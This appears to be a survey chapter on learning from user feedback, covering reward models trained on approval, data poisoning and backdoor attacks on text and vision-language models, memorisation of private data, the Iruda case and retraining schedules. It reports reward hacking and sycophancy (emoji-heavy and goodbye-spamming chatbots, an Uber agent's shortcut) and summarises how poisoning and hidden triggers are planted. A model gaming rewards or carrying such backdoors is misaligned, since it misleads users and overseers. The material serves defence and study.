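Meta published a more controlled test of training on approval in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained a reward model on a million examples to predict which chatbot responses would receive a heart, a reaction users could add to messages. They then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter chatbot that differed only in how much weight this prediction had, and tested each on at least a million prompts from real users.

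| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in hearts received | Helpfulness score | Safety violations | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1.53 | 11.4% | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 12.8% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 12.7% | 2.8% |

The largest gain was about 28%, with a 95% range of 19% to 37%. In absolute terms it was small, from about 1,000 to 1,280 hearts per million prompts, because users gave hearts to only 0.1% of messages. The gain came with a 16% fall in the helpfulness score.

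The versions trained for hearts became more cheerful and asked about half as many follow-up questions. They also said goodbye more often, because users tend to give a heart at the end of a conversation. In the logs, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive a heart. The version with the highest weight on hearts sometimes said goodbye in every turn, even when the user gave no sign of leaving.

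The reward model predicted approval well. Across ten earlier chatbots, its average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts during A/B tests. But Han and colleagues found that it distinguished factual answers from false ones poorly.

Another Meta project relied less on users' reactions. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a model that plays fictional characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team drew conversations from live traffic, but trained annotators supplied most of the preferences because users' signals stayed noisy even after heavy filtering. Seven of the eight versions released after the public launch increased engagement in week-long A/B tests.

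Version 12 was the exception. The reward model for user traffic scored its answers above the previous version's in 70.7% of comparisons, while the reward model for internal conversations did so in only 43.7%. With real users, engagement per active user fell by 2.9%. Version 12 had learned to score well on one reward model, partly by using many emojis. Nie and colleagues now treat a win rate above 65%, or a large gap between the two reward models, as a warning. A stockroom could run the same check by comparing its decoder's judgments with those of a second judge trained on different data.

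The reward models also went out of date. One trained on data up to September 2024 agreed with annotators on 72.5% of that month's comparisons but only 57.5% of December's, where guessing would give 50%. Retraining the chatbot without updating its reward model would therefore steer it towards outdated preferences. Nie and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning on prompts from the latest version's traffic produced 10.6% more engagement per active user than training on prompts from earlier versions. This supports Cursor's case for on-policy data, although both results concern reinforcement learning.

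Some general abilities declined, as in the forgetting experiments. Training started from Llama 3.1 70B and included some of that model's original fine-tuning data. Even so, version 7, the last before the launch, scored 50.5% on a mathematics test, compared with 68.0% for the Llama model, and 66.6% on a programming test, compared with 86.0%.

### A habit that spread between models

A reward for a narrow purpose can change behaviour elsewhere. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins to a reward for "Nerdy", one of the personalities users could choose, rather than to user votes. The habit began to grow with GPT-5.1, when mentions of goblins rose by 175%. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, the reward tended to score answers higher if they mentioned goblins or gremlins.

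Responses using the Nerdy personality made up 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but contained 66.7% of its goblin mentions, about 78 times the rate per response without that personality. During training, however, goblin mentions grew almost as quickly in answers without it. Some of the model's answers then became fine-tuning data for later models, which reinforced the habit.

OpenAI retired the personality, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before these changes and still had the habit, so the company added an instruction against it to its coding product. Stockroom staff could look for such a habit by comparing how often words and phrases appear when successive versions of the model answer the same questions.

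### Lasting work and momentary approval

Cursor's main measure depends on what users do with an edit. If they keep bad code, the program may fail or a colleague may object, so keeping an edit is some evidence that it worked. A user risks nothing by giving a thumbs-up and often gives it before testing the advice. This difference probably explains part of the contrast between Composer and GPT-4o, though the companies also differed in their users, products and training methods.

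How far a signal can be trusted depends on whether a wrong answer would eventually cause a reaction that the log records, not only on how long the signal takes to observe. The sycophantic version of GPT-4o did well on daily return, which takes longer to observe than a vote but still measures whether people like the product. Lasting edits are also imperfect evidence, because faulty code can survive when nobody reads it.

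In the stockroom, a thank-you message is a signal similar to the thumbs-up. A better signal is whether the count a worker enters in the inventory is confirmed by the next physical check. This signal takes longer to arrive, but the delay is acceptable for an assistant that is updated every 50 days. Cursor expects a similar trade-off as Composer takes on longer tasks, because feedback will come less often but reflect a complete result. If the stockroom assistant keeps a voting button, it should also ask for a reason, as NVIDIA's internal assistant does in *Adaptive Data Flywheel* (2025), because "wrong count" and "too long" call for different corrections.

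An acceptance test also needs a measure that the training didn't reward. OpenAI trained on votes and then used votes in its A/B test, so the test was likely to favour the behaviour the votes had encouraged. Han and colleagues saw the harm because they measured helpfulness separately.

### What the companies leave out

None of these companies published the logs, which contain private conversations and code, so outsiders can't repeat the training or check how the companies interpreted users' reactions. The companies also choose what to report. Cursor can release several versions a day, but it gives A/B results only for Composer 1.5 and doesn't say how many versions failed its checks. OpenAI explained its GPT-4o update after a public failure, but similar problems that nobody noticed would go unreported.

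The effect of user feedback is also hard to isolate when a company changes several things at once. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that the later Composer 2.5 scored 63.2% on CursorBench, close to the best competing models. But Cursor had built on open-weight models from the Chinese company Moonshot, so we can't tell from the score how much users' reactions contributed. Han and colleagues' test is more informative because only the weight on hearts differed.

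The A/B tests were short as well. A week-long test can detect a sudden loss of engagement, but not a gradual decline in users' judgement or in the model's rarely used skills. The results also don't show how the loops would perform if users deliberately gave false feedback.

### Products that work with images

Few company reports describe VLMs that learn from their users' reactions. The closest is Alibaba's *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (2026), which covers a model that creates and edits pictures instead of answering questions. The model's update system collects failures from tests and online users, then applies one of three remedies to each. If the model lacks knowledge, the system finds or creates training examples, which people review. If the model has the ability but behaves badly, the system adjusts the rewards for reinforcement learning. If the model misunderstood the request, the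 system improves how it rewrites users' prompts. The report gives no separate results for the update system, so its contribution to the model's quality is unknown.

The furniture retailer Wayfair also reports adjusting a visual product without retraining. It uses VLMs to assess customers' photographs of damaged goods. Wayfair's *Vision-Language Models in the Wild* explains that the company controls errors through narrower instructions, fixed answer formats and an "undetermined" option, with a safe default for uncertain cases.

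Uber uses a group of AI agents to improve restaurants' food photographs. In the talk covered by AI Engineer's *Building Closed-Loop Evals for a Multimodal Agent at Uber Scale* (2026), Soumya Gupta and Jai Chopra say that human labellers regularly check live samples. When the labels differ from the agents' decisions, another agent finds the faulty component and rewrites its prompt or settings. The new configuration must pass a fixed benchmark before release, and Uber can quickly restore the old one. For feedback from internal testing, the system also replays flagged examples, including good ones, to check that a correction hasn't broken something else.

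Feedback can push such a system towards an unhelpful shortcut even when its weights don't change. After a quality check rejected one creative edit, Uber's editing agent switched to a generic ceramic bowl, which Chopra described as reward hacking. In another case, the system rejected an edit because neither the original photograph nor the edited one clearly showed whether a dish contained eight wontons. A stockroom assistant likewise needs to be able to say that it can't count the rolls in a closed carton. Composer asked needless questions, which is a reason to check after every update that the stockroom assistant still answers when the count is visible.

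## Attack and privacy experiments on user-supplied training data

All users of a deployed model share the same weights, so when the model is trained on its interaction log, one person's feedback can change everyone's answers. Much bad feedback is honest error, but people can also give it deliberately, which security researchers call poisoning. For example, a stockroom worker who steals tape might want the assistant to report 12 rolls for cartons that hold 24. The log is also a privacy risk because its photographs can show people and documents unrelated to the user's question. The feedback experiments used text models, while those on poisoned pictures and memorised photographs used VLMs.

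### Voting for false answers

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) tested an attacker who could write prompts and vote on the answers, but could not write the answers or touch the training data. The team worded requests so that the model would produce a false statement in roughly half of its replies, then upvoted the replies that contained it. Training made the model more likely to produce the false statement, including in response to ordinary questions about the subject.

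The main test used KTO to train Zephyr-7B, a text model with 7 billion parameters, on 200 poisoned examples mixed with 1,800 ordinary ones. The results were cross-checked on Qwen2.5-7B.

| False content | Multiple choice, before | Multiple choice, after | Open-ended answers, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| An invented animal | 5% | 51% or 65%, depending on the attacker's wording | Original answers |
| False financial news | 34% | 81% | Original answers |
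| Insecure program code | – | 53% | 60% |

When Hillel and colleagues put the false answers about the animal directly into the training data, the model chose them in 97% of multiple-choice questions and gave them in 93% of open-ended ones. Its score on a short test of general knowledge fell only from 63.2% to 62.9%. After the attack by votes alone, the score stayed around 60%.

The attack is less dangerous to an assistant that writes its own answers than the multiple-choice results suggest. Even when 5,000 of 10,000 examples were poisoned, the model gave the false answer to only 16% of open-ended questions. Insecure code was much easier to plant, probably because the model could already write it and only had to become more likely to do so. The attack was also weaker with DPO, where the team reports 11% on multiple-choice questions and 5% on open-ended ones.

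Workers in the stockroom have more power than this, because the log stores their corrections as training targets. A worker who types that a carton holds 12 rolls is writing the answer that the next version will learn. The results from attacks with direct access to the training data are therefore the better guide to this risk. Training only on approved answers would be safer but would discard the most informative events.

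An attacker can also plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular cue. Sun, Du and colleagues (2024), in *FDI*, built a code-completion system that kept training on its users' feedback. A small number of crafted samples made it suggest insecure code, advertisements or malicious libraries. They point out that an attacker can open fake accounts, test which samples get past the filters, and check after each release whether the attack worked. Frequent updates therefore give an attacker more attempts.

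Keeping corrections in an external store makes bad entries easier to delete, but it doesn't prevent the attack. Sun and colleagues also manipulated a system that only retrieved past feedback as examples, without updating its weights.

### Why the number of bad examples matters

A large log may not dilute a few bad events enough to make them harmless. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained text models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch and planted a backdoor that made them write gibberish after a certain phrase. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with about 250 at every model size, even though the largest models saw over 20 times more clean text than the smallest. Those 250 or so documents made up 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training data.

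Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests that contained a cue. For a given number of poisoned examples, raising the number of clean ones from 1,000 to 100,000 hardly changed the attack's success rate. Hillel and colleagues found that 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 clean ones raised how often a model chose false financial news from 34% to 73%.

Hillel and colleagues suggest that the poisoned examples all push the model in one direction, while most clean ones push it in unrelated directions. The approximation used earlier for forgetting makes this more precise. If $n_p$ poisoned and $n_c$ clean examples each contribute one small training step, the loss on the attacker's false answer changes by about

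$$\Delta L_{\text{false}} \approx -\eta\left(n_p\; g_{\text{false}}\cdot g_p + n_c\; g_{\text{false}}\cdot \bar g_c\right)$$

where $g_{\text{false}}$ is the gradient of that loss, $g_p$ the gradient of a poisoned example and $\bar g_c$ the average gradient of the clean ones. Suppose the first product is 0.5 and the second is −0.001. Then 100 poisoned examples contribute 50, and 10,000 clean ones take away only 10.

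Unlike other clean examples, those on the same subject directly contradict the false answer. If ten honest workers correct the count for the same carton, their corrections compete with the thief's. Poisoning should therefore work best on products that few other people ask about. It would also take little effort, since the thief could supply 100 of the stockroom's 1,000 events with two false corrections a day.

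### When clean data strengthens the poison

Clean data can even enable an attack that would otherwise fail. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, demonstrated this with a small network that classifies handwritten digits. They added a white patch to one corner of each of 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 and labelled them all as 7. They then tested whether the patch would also make the network misclassify 5, 6, 8 and 9, which had never appeared with it in training.

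At first, the network classified only 9.8% of those patched digits as 7. Adding 9,000 correctly labelled images of 0 to 4 without the patch raised that to 60.5%. Adding the same number of correctly labelled images of the other digits lowered it to 6.2%, so the similarity of the clean data mattered more than the amount.

In the poisoned images, the patch always appears on a digit from 0 to 4, so the network can't tell which of the two explains the label 7. The clean images show that the digits alone do not, which leaves the patch. Clarke and colleagues describe this with a simple regression model. The strength of the backdoor, from 0 to 1, is

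$$L = \frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{c}{n_p} + \dfrac{c}{a + q\,n_c}}$$

where $q$ measures how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones. The constants $a$ and $c$ represent how strongly training resists linking the behaviour to the task and to the cue. With their illustrative values of 50 and 1,500, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give a strength of 0.03. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises it to 0.76.

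The effect also appeared in language models. Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 600 examples in which a user named Michael asked for a bird and received an obsolete 19th-century name. When they asked it unrelated questions as Michael, 8.1% of its answers sounded as if they came from the 19th century. Adding 20,000 examples with other users and current bird names raised that share to 71.9%.

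These results may fit with those of Souly and colleagues. Their fine-tuning data always included refusals of harmful requests without the cue, which may be why adding more clean data to what was already there made so little difference.

An interaction log contains the same kind of contrast, because honest users ask similar questions in a similar format. Training a trial model on a suspicious batch alone could make the batch look harmless. The staff would have to train trial models on the full mixture, one with the batch and one without it. Clarke and colleagues tested only small models on poison they built themselves, so how often this happens in real logs is unknown.

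### What pictures add

An attacker can hide a cue in a VLM's images as well as its text. *BackdoorVLM* (2025) compares text cues, image cues and combinations of the two on LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B. About 1% of the fine-tuning data, or roughly 200 examples, was poisoned. The table shows how often the cue made the model refuse to answer or include a wrong object in its description.

| Cue | Refusal, LLaVA | Refusal, Qwen | Wrong object, LLaVA | Wrong object, Qwen |
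|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 100% | 99.9% | 73.0% | 77.5% |
| Small patch in the picture | 0% | 5.2% | 17.1% | 19.9% |
| Pattern blended over a large area | 97.3% | 64.3% | 70.2% | 36.3% |
| Text and image together | 100% | 100% | 77.5% | 38.8% |

Text was a more reliable cue than images. When the training data combined both, the models mostly learned the text and ignored the image. But how weak the small patch was depended on how much of the data was poisoned. At 5%, it produced refusals in over 99% of cases, including with LoRA adapters.

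Scores on ordinary questions about pictures fell by only about 1.5 points. The poison may not have caused even this small drop, because the comparison was with the original models before any fine-tuning.

An attacker can also poison pictures while keeping every answer in the training data correct. In *CBV*, Guo, Qin and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to redraw the most important part of each poisoned picture and left the caption unchanged. The new picture looked natural, but its features in an image encoder resembled those of a picture containing the cue. With 5% of the data poisoned, four VLMs described people as dogs in 84% to 88% of the pictures that contained the cue. Earlier methods that left the captions unchanged succeeded less than 15% of the time.

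This attack is well suited to interaction logs. An attacker could upload an altered photograph, get a correct answer and approve it. Checking the answer would reveal nothing wrong, and the alterations are hard to see in the examples that Guo and colleagues print. However, they assumed that the attacker would publish a poisoned dataset, and they did not test the attack through user feedback. The attack would be harder to carry out against a stockroom app that accepts only photographs taken with its own camera.

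*Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Models with Stealthy Semantic Manipulation* (2025) describes an attack triggered by the meaning of the input, so a reviewer has no odd patch or phrase to look for.

### Personal data in photographs

A photograph of a carton can also show a colleague's face or a delivery label with someone's home address. Counting rolls requires neither, and the training loss covers only the answer, so it would be reasonable to hope that the model learns nothing about the rest of the picture.

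Wen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Cross-Modality Memorization in Vision-Language Models*, tested whether Gemma-3-4b memorizes private numbers in its training images when the task doesn't require them. They created pictures of 100 fictional people, printed a private three-digit number on each, and trained the model to name the person. They then showed it new pictures with either the person's own number or somebody else's and compared the losses. If the model had ignored the numbers during training, the loss would have been lower with the person's own number about half the time. After 100 passes through the training data, it was lower about 70% of the time.

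Attempts to make the model output the numbers almost always failed, so the experiment shows that the numbers left a trace in the weights, but not that an ordinary user could extract them. A stockroom update would also make far fewer than 100 passes over its data. *Beyond Disclosure* (2026) reports that models memorise rare, unique or repeated sequences more readily, and that larger models memorise more. An address on a delivery label is unique, and several photographs of the same parcel would repeat it.

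An update can also expose personal data that is not in the log. In *Reinforcement Learning on Benign Facts Amplifies Leakage of Memorized Private Data*, Zhang and Mireshghallah (2026) trained text models on about 1,000 harmless factual questions, then tried to extract 200 email addresses that the models might have memorised in their original training. DeepSeek-V3.1 revealed 31 addresses before the update and 74 after it. It produced none of 100 invented addresses, so it was not just guessing more often.

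Zhang and Mireshghallah reported results for the checkpoint that leaked the most, so a typical update might do less harm. But DeepSeek refused at the same rate before and after training, and the smallest model, whose scores they tracked throughout training, showed no lasting decline in general knowledge. An acceptance test that covers only ability and refusals would miss the leak. Supervised fine-tuning can have a similar effect. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026) describes how researchers extracted pieces of New York Times articles from ChatGPT after fine-tuning it through its public interface.

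### The Iruda case

The South Korean company Scatter Lab trained its chatbot Iruda on private messages from the app KakaoTalk, which it had collected through its other services, including one called Science of Love. According to Choi's *Sexual Harassment, Homophobia, and KakaoTalk Chat Collection?*, Science of Love users complained in January 2021 that their conversations, including real names, seemed to have leaked.

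Verdict reports that training data containing names and other personal information also became public on GitHub, and that the company had collected information on 200,000 children under 14. This exposure is better documented than what the chatbot repeated, the evidence for which comes from users' reports. Scatter Lab apologised and made the GitHub page private, according to Asia Economy.

In April 2021, South Korea's privacy regulator found eight violations by the developer of the chatbot Iruda and imposed penalties of 103.3 million won (about $93,000), or about 170 won for each of the roughly 600,000 people affected. Jo's *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' Developer Fined 103.3 Million Won for 'KakaoTalk Conversation Theft'* reports that this was the first such sanction against an AI company.

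According to Hogan Lovells' *Class Action Plaintiffs v. Scatter Lab*, a Seoul court found in June 2025 that Scatter Lab had used about 9.4 billion lines of conversation without clear, meaningful consent. The court rejected the arguments that the data was sufficiently pseudonymised and that the training counted as scientific research. It awarded the plaintiffs up to 400,000 won each, and the case is under appeal.

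### Consent and deletion

The ruling suggests that agreeing to use a service is not the same as agreeing to have one's data used to train a model. Photographs make consent harder because the person who takes one can't agree for everyone in it. A stockroom worker may also find it hard to refuse an employer. The assistant should therefore work just as well for people who keep their exchanges out of the training data.

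Withdrawing consent later is a technical problem as well as a legal one, because deleting a record doesn't change a model that has already trained on it. Scatter Lab promised to delete people's information from its database on request, though Asia Economy notes that the company gave no procedure.

The reliable remedy is to retrain without the record. If every update starts from the original model, the staff can leave the record out of the next run. If each update continues from the previous version, removing a record from the third update after the seventh means returning to version two and repeating five updates. In either design, the staff would also have to delete the old adapters they keep for rollbacks and any copies of the record in the replay store or the test sets.

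Machine unlearning tries to remove information from a model without retraining it from scratch. Wen and colleagues tested a simple form by training their model to attach different names to the people it had learned. When the model had learned people from photographs but the new training used written descriptions, it could still recognise most of them in photographs. Removing a person's name from the text of a log may therefore not stop the model from recognising their face.

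### Vetting the data before training

A cap on each worker's events would limit poisoning as well as bias. It should be a fixed number, because the number of bad examples matters more than their share. A 1% cap would allow 10 events in a batch of 1,000 but 1,000 in a batch of 100,000. But there is no known safe number. Hillel and colleagues' attack succeeded with 100 examples, fewer than Souly and colleagues needed. On a public service, an attacker can also get around a cap with the fake accounts that Sun and colleagues describe.

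Source tracking means recording which account supplied each event. It lets the staff remove everything a dishonest worker contributed and retrain, though it doesn't stop the attack itself. It also makes it possible to fulfill deletion requests. Without it, the staff could only hope that later training would remove the effects of the poisoned data. In one test by Souly and colleagues, further clean training weakened a backdoor only slowly. The tracking records are themselves personal data, so few people should have access to them.

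Another safeguard is to accept a changed count only after two workers have reported it independently. The thief would then need an accomplice, but the rule would delay corrections for rare products, which may get only one report in 50 days. A match with the supplier's delivery note is better evidence, because the workers don't write the note.

Content screening works better for privacy than for poisoning. Software can blur faces and crop out labels before a photograph enters the log, and Wen and colleagues recommend this kind of filtering. Sun and colleagues found existing defences against poisoning ineffective, and one detection method that Guo and colleagues tried found only about 30% of their backdoors. Removing names from the log may help with both problems. In another of their experiments, Clarke and colleagues removed names from all the examples, and the backdoor disappeared in all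 nine settings.

Human review is practical at the stockroom's scale, since checking 1,000 events at 30 seconds each takes a little over eight hours. A reviewer with the delivery notes would catch false counts, but probably not the altered pictures that Guo and colleagues describe. Reviewers also see any private details in the photographs, so the blurring should happen before review.

Differential privacy is a training method that limits how much any one person's data can affect the model. It caps each user's influence on the weights and then adds random noise. For any outcome, such as the model revealing an address, it guarantees that

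$$P(\text{outcome with the user's data}) \le e^{\varepsilon}\, P(\text{outcome without it}) + \delta$$

where smaller values of $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ give stronger protection. With $\varepsilon = 1$ and a negligible $\delta$, an outcome that has a 1% chance without the user's data has at most a 2.7% chance with it. The same limit applies to a poisoner with one account. For five accounts working together, the factor grows to $e^5$, or about 148, and the limit becomes meaningless.

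This guarantee comes from a proof rather than an experiment, but the noise it requires lowers accuracy, especially with few users. The noise has to hide each person's contribution, which is a tiny part of what the model learns from a million people but about a twentieth of what it learns from 20 workers. Noise that large could easily drown out a correction that only one worker made.

An acceptance test can make up for some gaps in human review. If the staff test 50 of the stockroom's 1,000 products, they have a 5% chance of including the one the thief chose. They could instead run the old and new versions of the model on a photograph of every product and check each answer that changed. That would catch the false count of 12 rolls, but not a backdoor whose cue appears in none of the photographs. In *BackdoorVLM*, most of the successfully poisoned models showed no sign of the planted behaviour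 until the cue appeared.

The test can't replace caps or source tracking, because it doesn't limit what one person can teach the model or identify which events to remove. It also can't replace consent and the removal of private details, which have to come before training because any address the test finds in the model's answers is already in the weights.

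## When to update: thresholds, calendars and performance triggers

Every update takes stockroom staff time, because somebody has to vet the events, run the training and test the result. Delaying an update leads to more mistakes as the model ages. A good trigger balances the staff time against the mistakes. It can use a count of events, a date, a fall in measured performance or a drift detector, which is a statistical test for change in the inputs or in the model's errors.

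### The best interval between updates

Suppose the assistant's error rate is lowest right after an update and then grows by $d$ a day. If $n$ questions arrive daily and each error costs $v$, the additional errors over an interval of $T$ days cost $nvdT^2/2$. Adding the cost $C$ of the update and dividing by $T$ gives

$$\text{cost per day} = \frac{C}{T} + \frac{nvdT}{2}$$

A longer interval lowers the first term and raises the second. The sum is smallest when the two are equal, which happens at

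$$T^* = \sqrt{\frac{2C}{nvd}}$$

The stockroom assistant answers 200 questions a day. Suppose its error rate grows by 0.1 percentage points a day ($d$ = 0.001), an error wastes $2 of a worker's time, and an update costs $500. The best interval is then 50 days, in which the log gains 1,000 events. At that interval, updates and the additional errors each cost an average of $10 a day.

These inputs can be rough estimates. Updating twice as often or half as often would cost $25 a day instead of $20, so even a fourfold error in $d$ raises the cost by only 25%. A lasting change in drift or traffic still requires a new threshold.

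| Situation | Best interval | Best threshold | Lowest daily cost | Cost if fixed at 1,000 events | Cost if fixed at 50 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 50 days | 1,000 events | $20 | $20 | $20 |
| Drift four times faster | 25 days | 500 events | $40 | $50 | $50 |
| Traffic four times higher | 25 days | 2,000 events | $40 | $50 | $50 |

When drift speeds up, a counter fixed at 1,000 events and a calendar fixed at 50 days both trigger updates too late. When traffic grows, the counter triggers updates too often and the calendar too rarely. Counting only corrections would help a little with faster drift, since corrections would also arrive faster.

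Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, base their analysis on a similar ratio, dividing the cost of retraining by the cost of getting every prediction wrong for one period. For the stockroom, the ratio is 500 / (200 × 2) = 1.25, so retraining costs as much as 1.25 days of entirely wrong answers. They also prove a limit on how often retraining can pay off, which for these numbers rules out any update over a horizon of 36 days or less. The formula above gives a later break-even point. A single update halfway through a period of $H$ days saves $nvdH^2/4$, which exceeds $500 only if $H$ is above 71 days, so an update would not recover its cost if the company plans to replace the assistant within ten weeks.

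### When updates fail or drift is uneven

The most important assumption is that each update succeeds completely. If an update removes only a share $R$ of the accumulated error, and later updates can remove more of what is left, the best interval becomes

$$T^* = \sqrt{\frac{2C}{nvd}\cdot\frac{R}{2-R}}$$

With $R$ at 0.5, the interval between updates falls from 50 days to 29. Partial success is therefore a reason to update more often, but only if another round of training would fix what the last one missed.

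Harmful updates have the opposite effect. Suppose one update in ten passes its test but makes an extra 15% of answers wrong for 50 days. Each such update causes 1,500 errors, which cost $3,000, so the average cost of an update rises by $300. With $C$ at $800, the best interval is 63 days.

The formula also leaves out how much data an update needs. If drift became four times faster, its best threshold would be 500 events, which might be too few to learn from. Kongsilp's threshold of five lessons did not prevent collapse. But waiting for several thousand events may add little, since the library robot's accuracy levelled off after about 1,350 photographs.

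The assumed drift of about 36 points a year is high. The models tested on dated web images aged more slowly, and at a tenth of the assumed rate the best interval would be 158 days. Very heavy traffic would shorten the interval to 12 hours at 2 million questions a day, with the other values unchanged. That is not far from Cursor's five-hour cycle, although an update for such a service costs far more than the assumed $500.

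Errors don't always grow steadily either. If a large supplier changes all its cartons at once and the error rate jumps by 10 points, the additional mistakes cost $40 a day. An early update would pay for itself in about 13 days, however recent the last one was. Neither a counter nor a calendar detects such a jump, which is the main argument for measuring performance.

### Calendars compared with alarms

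Retraining on alarms can work less well than retraining on a calendar, though. *When to Retrain* (Dasari, 2026) compared three triggers in 3,933 simulated runs of a simple linear classifier, with each run limited to 5, 10 or 20 retrainings. The first trigger retrained the model at regular intervals, and the second did so when the recent error rate passed a threshold. The third used ADWIN, a drift detector that looks for a difference in error rate between the older and newer parts of a window of predictions.

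The table shows average accuracy on artificial data after the right answers began to change, for a model that stayed fixed between retrainings.

| Trigger | Sudden change | Gradual change | Recurring change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular intervals | 70.3% | 71.2% | 56.0% |
| Error threshold | 61.8% | 61.4% | 60.1% |
| ADWIN | 61.4% | 55.2% | 57.8% |
| Never retrained | 48.9% | 50.1% | 52.5% |

Updating on a calendar also had the highest average on real data about network attacks and loan defaults. Updating in response to alarms did better only when the data kept switching between two states, and that advantage could be due to chance.

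The error threshold was too sensitive. Dasari set it at 27%, just above the normal error rate of about 24%, so random variation often set it off. It used 66% to 77% of its retrainings before anything had changed. ADWIN had the opposite problem and used only 30% of its retrainings under gradual change. In its basic form, it reports a change when the two parts of the window differ in error rate by more than

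$$\epsilon = \sqrt{\frac{1}{2m}\ln\frac{4w}{\delta}}, \qquad \frac{1}{m} = \frac{1}{w_0}+\frac{1}{w_1}$$

where $w_0$ and $w_1$ are the sizes of the two parts, $w$ is their total and $\delta$ is the tolerated rate of false alarms. With Dasari's settings, a window of 500 and a $\delta$ of 0.002, two equal halves have to differ by 23.5 points. A slow decline rarely produces such a gap within one window.

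The limit on retrainings favored the calendar, which spread them over the whole run, while the error threshold could use them all at once. When Dasari made retraining slow, which forced a gap between updates, the error threshold's accuracy after a sudden change rose from 49.3% to 71.7%, about the same as the calendar's. Much of the threshold's deficit therefore came from having no minimum gap between updates, and one is easy to add.

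In another set of runs, the model also learned a little from every example as it arrived. In those runs, no retraining trigger improved on never retraining by enough to matter in practice. This result is a poor guide for a VLM because the simulation supplied the right answer immediately after every prediction. The stockroom's verdicts are rarer and sometimes wrong, so learning from each one immediately would be risky.

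### Change that matters and change that doesn't

A drift detector that monitors inputs can flag harmless changes. Dasari rejected one fraud dataset for the experiment because 190 of its 428 features had shifted without any consistent loss of accuracy. *Pseudo-Label-Triggered Retraining from Forecast Errors for Online Time Series Forecasting* (2026) also notes that retraining is not always worthwhile after a detected change. Its trigger learns from recent forecast errors to predict when performance will soon get worse.

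In the stockroom, a new phone camera would change every photograph but might not affect the answers. A more serious problem would arise if a supplier began packing 24 rolls in the same box that used to hold 12, because the correct count would change but the photographs wouldn't. A detector that compares images would miss this, and only corrections, delivery notes or a physical count could reveal it.

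Detectors work better when the appearance itself changes. Böther, Robroek and colleagues (2023), in *Modyn*, tested triggers on Yearbook, a collection of portrait photographs spanning decades. Their detector turned the photographs into vectors and compared older and newer ones by their maximum mean discrepancy:

$$\text{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}\,k(x,x') + \mathbb{E}\,k(y,y') - 2\,\mathbb{E}\,k(x,y)$$

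Here $x$ and $x'$ are older photographs, $y$ and $y'$ are newer ones, and $k$ measures how similar two photographs are. The result is zero if the two groups come from the same distribution, and it grows as photographs resemble their own group more than the other.

Retraining on every year of photographs took 75 updates and gave an average accuracy of 93.1%. Retraining every three years took 26 updates and reached 92.8%. A detector that set its own threshold from its recent scores reached 92.7% with 14 updates, and a manually tuned one reached 90.1% with eight. Unlike Dasari's ADWIN, these detectors compared the images instead of tracking errors, and they had no budget limit.

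Performance triggers also worked well where correct labels were available, but they were sensitive to the threshold. On a collection of about 2 million titles of scientific papers, an accuracy threshold of 75% triggered 154 updates and one of 70% triggered 12. Before adopting a threshold, the stockroom should run it on its past logs to see how many updates it would have triggered.

### Including the cost of an update

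None of these triggers depends on the cost of an update. Regol and colleagues calculated that, on electricity price data, the best possible schedule would retrain 5.6 times on average when retraining was cheap and never when it was expensive. ADWIN retrained once on average in both cases.

Their own method forecasts the accuracy of the current model and possible future ones, with an uncertainty range for each. It then compares pessimistic estimates of the total cost of retraining now and of keeping the current model. It retrained 2.5 times on average when the cost of retraining was low and 0.1 times when it was high. On wildlife photographs from camera traps, its total cost was 18% below that of the next best method and 22% above the best possible, though in only three trials. In the main experiments, the method had eight earlier models and datasets to learn from, which the stockroom would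 need more than a year of updates to collect.

A simpler way to control the cost is to enforce a long-run budget. Piaseczny, Shisher and colleagues (2025), in *RCCDA*, keep a running debt that rises with each update and falls as time passes:

$$Q_{t+1} = \max\left(0,\; Q_t + \lambda\,\pi_t - \bar\lambda\right)$$

where $\lambda$ is the cost of one update, $\pi_t$ is 1 if an update takes place and 0 otherwise, and $\bar\lambda$ is the allowance per day. An update goes ahead only if its expected benefit, estimated from recent losses and multiplied by a chosen weight, exceeds

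$$\lambda Q_t + \tfrac{1}{2}\lambda^2 - \bar\lambda\lambda$$

If an update uses 1 unit of the stockroom's budget, which grows by 0.02 units a day, the debt is 0.98 units right after an update and zero 49 days later. As the debt shrinks, the benefit required to trigger another update falls from 1.46 to 0.48, so a severe problem can trigger an early update but a small one has to wait. The method outperformed four alternatives on three image datasets and one text dataset while staying within its budget. It accounts only for accuracy on current data, so forgetting needs a separate check.

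### A trigger based on ten attempts

The performance trigger in *ExpReS-VLA*, where a robot model starts fine-tuning when fewer than eight of its last ten attempts succeed, can also raise false alarms. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability $p$, the chance that a given window of ten sets off the trigger is

$$P = \sum_{k=0}^{7}\binom{10}{k}p^k(1-p)^{10-k}$$

A model that succeeds 90% of the time sets off the performance trigger in 7% of windows. A model at the 80% threshold sets it off in 32% of windows, and one that has fallen to 60% sets it off in 83%.

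A false alarm wastes very little of this robot's time, because training with 12 demonstrations takes 31 seconds on one graphics processor. The system stores successes and failures separately. During training, it adds the earlier experiences most similar to the current scene to each batch and learns to tell good movements from failed ones.

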